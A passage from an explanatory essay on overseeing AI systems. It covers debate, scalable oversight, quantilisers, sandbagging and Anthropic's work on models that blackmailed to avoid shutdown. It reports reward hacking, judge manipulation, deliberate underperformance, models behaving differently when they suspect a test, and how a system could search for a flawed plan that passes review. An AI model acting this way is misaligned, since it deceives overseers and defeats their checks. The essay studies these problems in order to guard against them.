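In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, the gap between him and his advisers was wider, and he lost. At the decisive moment, one liar told him to take a rook, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Short of time, Max took the rook and lost his queen on the next move. Afterwards he was sure that the adviser who had told him to take the rook had been lying, and once he learned that there were two liars, he correctly named the other. The honest adviser had struggled to explain his suggestions because Max couldn't follow lines of more than a move or two.

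Alex made good choices while trusting the wrong person, and Max lost even though he could identify the liars afterwards. So judging the advisers and judging their moves are different skills, at least in principle. It's hard to conclude much else from the two games, and the organiser never arranged a third. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% without help, so one win is only mild evidence that the advice was useful. The second game had a different player, opponent and set of advisers, and Max sometimes misread the chess notation.

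### Verdicts and evidence

The advisers in these games recommended moves, but an adviser can also supply facts and leave the conclusion to the judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared the two approaches. People rated whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with varying amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on about 60% of these, and unaided people did better.

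| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | significantly lower than with no help |

People who saw the full explanation did best when the AI was right but were misled when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Evidence alone raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, because it helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

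In another version, people saw two full explanations, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This removed the over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because they ignored both explanations. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest another reason. The AI was worse at judging these sentences than the people it was helping, so it had little to offer as a critic. The two explanations also didn't respond to each other, so this was a weak test of debate.

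Once people from the same pool had more practice, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full explanation with a verdict and confidence score made them significantly less accurate than with no help.

### Three minutes for each answer

The people in this study could probably have settled most of the sentences with enough research, but they rated about 14 an hour. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats this shortage of time as the central difficulty and recommends considering how much human effort is available for each action. If an AI submits 10,000 changes to a company's software and reviewers have 500 hours, each change gets three minutes. In that time, reviewers may miss a security hole that any of them would find in a day.

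On this view, a critic is valuable even if it never finds anything a person couldn't, because it helps the reviewer decide where to spend the three minutes. Developers could also have people judge fewer actions more carefully, if models can learn enough from fewer examples. Speed matters as well as cost, since an AI agent may have to wait for approval before it continues.

The essay's view explains Max's blunder well. It partly explains obfuscated arguments, in which a person could check any single step but there are too many to check them all. But a critic saves time only if it can find the bad step. When neither debater can find it, the reviewer has to check steps at random. The essay also acknowledges that some actions could be too subtle to check even with an AI project's entire budget.

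### A rival with a reason to object

Comparison lets the judge assess an answer against the alternatives and objections that someone raised. How much the judge can infer about those nobody raised depends on whether a capable critic was trying to find the strongest ones. Elasky and colleagues' experiments bear on the critic's ability. The critic's aim also matters, because a critic trying to win will raise whatever persuades the judge.

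In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

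But in early trials, long critiques swayed the judge, and the critic soon learned to win almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will probably produce this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the players, but they note that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a good objection properly.

The dispatcher could also hire a critic for her planner's tours. A second planner from the same company would be a poor choice because it earns the same toll fees and has no reason to suggest a route that avoids them. A competitor's planner, paid only when it finds a shorter tour, would look for one. If it is good at finding shorter tours and finds none, she has strong evidence, though not proof, that today's tour is close to the shortest. But she still won't learn about the fees, just as she wouldn't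 from a proof that the tour is optimal.

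## When not knowing why an answer was chosen is dangerous

The dispatcher may never find out about the toll fees, and that may do her no harm. If she only needs a tour under 200 km, any such tour will do, and it makes no difference to her why the planner picked this one. People often accept an answer that meets their needs without knowing why it was chosen, and they are usually right to do so.

### Good enough

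In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually stop searching once an option meets a standard they have set, and rarely look for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. Simon and James March compared it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than for the sharpest one.

The first search takes far less work. If one tour in 20 is under 200 km, someone who tries tours at random will need 20 attempts on average to find one, however many tours exist. Simon also expected people to adjust the standard, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they aren't.

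To see when satisficing is safe, we can split the value of a plan a into two parts:

V(a) = f(a) − c(a),

where f(a) is the plan's score on the objective and c(a) is any harm that the requirements and the objective leave out. If c(a) is zero for every feasible plan, the most anyone can lose by accepting one is the optimality gap. For the 187 km tour, that is 16 km, whether the planner ranked tours by length, ranked them by fees or tossed a coin.

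The condition is strict, though, because c(a) has to be zero for every feasible plan, not just the typical one. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to cope with a world too complicated to optimise: find the best solution in a simplified version of it, or a satisfactory solution in a more realistic version. An optimisation solver does the first, and c(a) includes whatever the simplification omits.

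Simon's rule also doesn't determine which acceptable option the searcher finds first. In a haystack that nobody has arranged, this is a matter of chance. But an AI system's search methods determine which acceptable plan it finds first, and they may lead it to plans for which c(a) is large.

### Fifty thousand plans that pass review

Suppose a company asks an AI system to plan the transfer of its customer records to new computers, and skilled engineers review the plan. Of the plans that would pass their review, only 1 in 10,000 has a serious hidden flaw, such as a copy of the records that outsiders can reach. If the system picks one of these plans at random, the risk of such a flaw is 0.01%.

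Now suppose the system is looking for a plan with that flaw. It can predict what the engineers will accept, so it drafts plans privately, discards any that would fail, and continues until it has a flawed plan that would pass. If each passing plan has probability p of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n passing plans is flawed is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Passing plans searched | Chance of finding a flawed one |
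|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

In every row, the engineers see one plan, and it passes the same review. Passing is strong evidence that a plan is sound if it was picked at random, but almost no evidence if a system searched 50,000 plans and picked this one for its flaw. A machine-checked proof is no weaker for the failed attempts that came before it, but if a review lets through even a few bad plans, the number of attempts matters a lot.

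A stricter review offers limited protection. To keep the risk from a search of 50,000 plans to 1%, the engineers could let through only about one flawed plan for every five million they approve. That error rate is 500 times lower than their current rate, and the system could respond by searching more plans, which would raise the risk again.

The system doesn't have to be looking for the flaw, either. It may be looking for the cheapest plan, and then the risk depends on how the flaw affects the cost:

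| How the system picks from 50,000 passing plans | Chance that its plan is flawed |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.01% |
| The cheapest, if the flaw has no effect on cost | 0.01% |
| The cheapest, if every flawed plan costs less than every sound one | 99.3% |
| Any plan with the flaw, if there is one | 99.3% |
| Any plan without the flaw, if the system can recognise it | practically zero |

The third row is an extreme case, but leaving out a safeguard often saves money. The engineers can't tell from the plan which row describes their situation. They would need to know what the system was selecting for, and perhaps what information it has about the flaw, which is the problem of informed oversight.

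Taylor and colleagues describe the same effect in programs that learn to play video games for points. A learner that discovers a glitch worth a huge score will exploit it and ignore the rest of the game. A more capable learner can be worse at what the programmers wanted because it finds more glitches. Taylor and colleagues also imagine researchers who ask an AI system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but they wouldn't approve of one that spread robotic laboratories everywhere and badly damaged the biosphere, even though it could be a very efficient way to run experiments.

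The 99.3% figure assumes that the plans are independent. If the 50,000 plans are small variations on ten designs, and the flaw lies in the design, the chance of finding it is about 0.1%. But a system that understands the review well enough to write the flaw in deliberately may not need to search. So the number of plans a system considered is only a rough guide to how far the engineers can rely on their review.

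### Choosing at random from the top 1%

One response is to limit how much selection the system can do. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the long-term safety of AI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A program that always takes the highest-scoring action will do so however much harm the score leaves out.

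Taylor's alternative, the *quantiliser*, starts with plans that people already trust, such as those experienced engineers would write. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. With 50,000 plans and q = 1%, it keeps the top 500.

If 1 in 10,000 trusted plans is flawed, there are five flawed plans among the 50,000 on average. At worst they all rank in the best 500, so the risk is at most 5 in 500, or 1%. More generally, let P(a) be the probability that the trusted source produces plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The quantiliser discards some plans and scales up the probability of the rest by a factor of 1/q, so

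Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all plans gives

expected hidden cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under P.

This argument doesn't depend on the objective. Even a hostile system that ranked the plans to get a flawed one through could raise the risk from 0.01% to at most 1%, as long as it didn't write the plans or control the random choice. The engineers wouldn't need to know why it ranked one plan above another, because they would have limited how much its reasons could affect the risk.

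The price is that a quantiliser usually passes over the best plan. Suppose the scores of trusted plans follow a bell curve. The table shows the average score of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above the average trusted plan, and the risk if flawed plans always rank highest:

| Choice | Average score | Worst-case risk of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Any trusted plan, at random | 0 | 0.01% |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
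| Random plan from the top 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| Random plan from the top 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% |
| The best of 50,000 | 4.2 | 99.3% |

In this example, choosing from the top 1% gives up a little over a third of the possible improvement, which many companies would accept. The loss is much larger for tasks that people can't already do, because the inequality limits the probability of good outcomes as well as bad ones. If one in a billion plans written by human scientists would lead to a cure for Parkinson's disease, a quantiliser with q = 1% has at most a one in ten million chance of picking such a plan.

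The guarantee also depends on how rarely the trusted source produces flawed plans. If 1 in 100 of the engineers' own plans were flawed, q = 1% would guarantee nothing. In practice, the plans would probably come from an AI system trained to imitate engineers, and it might make mistakes that they wouldn't. To be 95% confident that its rate of flaws is no higher than 1 in 10,000, someone would have to examine about 30,000 of its plans and find no flaws. The review wouldn't be enough for this, because it misses these flaws.

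Planning in stages weakens the guarantee further. If a system picks from the top 1% at each of three stages, it can make a particular disastrous sequence up to a million times more likely than it was under the trusted source.

Taylor and colleagues use the term *mild optimisation* for the general aim of building systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. A satisficing system does stop, but it can still be unsafe because the first plan to meet its standard could be one that no engineer would have written. A quantiliser would almost never pick such a plan.

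### Sound work that could have been better

A plan can be free of flaws and still be much worse than another plan the system could have produced. Suppose the delivery planner could find a 172 km tour but proposes the 187 km one. The dispatcher can add up the distances and check every bridge without finding anything wrong.

A solver's bound would give her only a hint, because a gap of 16 km between the bound and the planner's tour could mean that the bound is loose, that the problem is hard or that the planner held back. She would learn more from an independent attempt. If another planner found a tour of 175 km, she would know that a better answer existed, but not that the first planner could have found it. Showing that would require getting a better answer from the same system, perhaps by training it on good answers or by changing what it expects to happen if it does well.

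AI researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, and experiments since 2024 have shown that language models can do it. Some models did worse on arithmetic tests after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove the skill. Researchers have also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A little further training on good answers often restored the ability, but this requires good answers to train on. These experiments used artificial settings, so they don't show how often models hold back in ordinary use.

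Not knowing why a delivery route was chosen does little harm, and none if 187 km really is good enough. The harm is greater when nobody can say in advance what a good answer would look like. Suppose a company uses an AI system to look for dangerous behaviour in other AI systems, and it reports twelve real problems. The list looks like honest work, but the company can't tell from it whether the system noticed a thirteenth problem and didn't report it.

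Slight underperformance on many tasks is especially hard to detect. Suppose a system would succeed at 60% of research tasks if it tried its best, but succeeds at only 55%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,500 tasks done the usual way and another 1,500 done with full effort, and they have no sure way of getting the system to make that effort.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers this *diffuse sandbagging* separately from other reversible threats. Anthropic thinks any catastrophic harm from it would probably be mitigated. Sandbagging also matters to the rest of the company's case, which begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. If a model deliberately failed a test of dangerous skills, its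 developers could conclude that it needed fewer safeguards.

### Behaving alike for different reasons

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a program in his laboratory that learned to classify bugs on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate, but for the wrong reason. The laboratory had made the slides for different types of bug on different days, and the size of the bubbles in them varied from day to day, so the program could identify the bugs by the bubbles.

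A slide of a familiar bug made on a different day could have exposed this, but more slides made in the same way would not have, because both rules give the same answers on them. Taylor and colleagues want a learning system to detect when its examples fit more than one rule, and to ask a person about the cases that would show which rule is right.

Tests of good behaviour have the same weakness. If a system behaves well in 3,000 situations picked at random from the ones it will face, its developers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. They can't extend that figure to different kinds of situations, where the system's behaviour depends on why it behaved well before. Copies of o3, for example, kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed their grader rewarded.

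*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to correct a fault in its Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three such tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

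The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation, and trained the model on those. Every example showed the right behaviour, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next they changed how they produced the examples. They gave the AI extra instructions while it generated each response, such as to be open about its reasoning and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training the model on the responses. The AI still resisted temptation in these examples, but it was now more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas before it had often just ignored the opportunity. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

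In the most efficient examples, a person rather than an AI faced the dilemma. The person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the AI for advice. The AI's answers followed Anthropic's *constitution*, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. A *token* in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
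|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked only after Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

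The model trained on advice also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests hadn't improved results on separate audits of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after training it on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training, scored 0% on the same family of tests. In situations far from its training, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the two models equally safe.

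The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that the training data caused the difference. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better controlled, and their results also suggest that the training data has an effect.

It is less clear whether a model trained on good reasons acts on them. In this study, "reasoning" means the explanation the model gives the user, and a model could learn to write good explanations that don't affect its choices. The best evidence against this is that training on advice changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. But the rewritten answers may have been better in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

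Other results suggest that good behaviour partly depended on the model identifying as Claude. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned about AI characters from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Even after such training, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, as did Opus 4.5.

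### When safety depends on limited abilities

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own. They add that models weren't yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. If a system can't do serious harm, its developers don't need to know why it chose an answer, just as the dispatcher doesn't need to know why a tour was chosen when any tour under 200 km will do.

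Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Part of its case was that earlier Anthropic models hadn't turned out to be severely misaligned. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in an outside review for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

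The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. A conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak, but the same argument can't be relied on for the next model.

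The evidence about models' reasons is also open to doubt. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because models that notice a test may behave differently in it. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will get the same score as one that behaves well on principle. Developers can't safely give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to use imitations. If they train a model not to misbehave in the imitations that fooled it, it may just become better at recognising them.

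Limited capabilities may not offer protection for much longer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Developers who rely on their models' limits need to measure those limits accurately, and a sandbagging model would seem less capable than it is.
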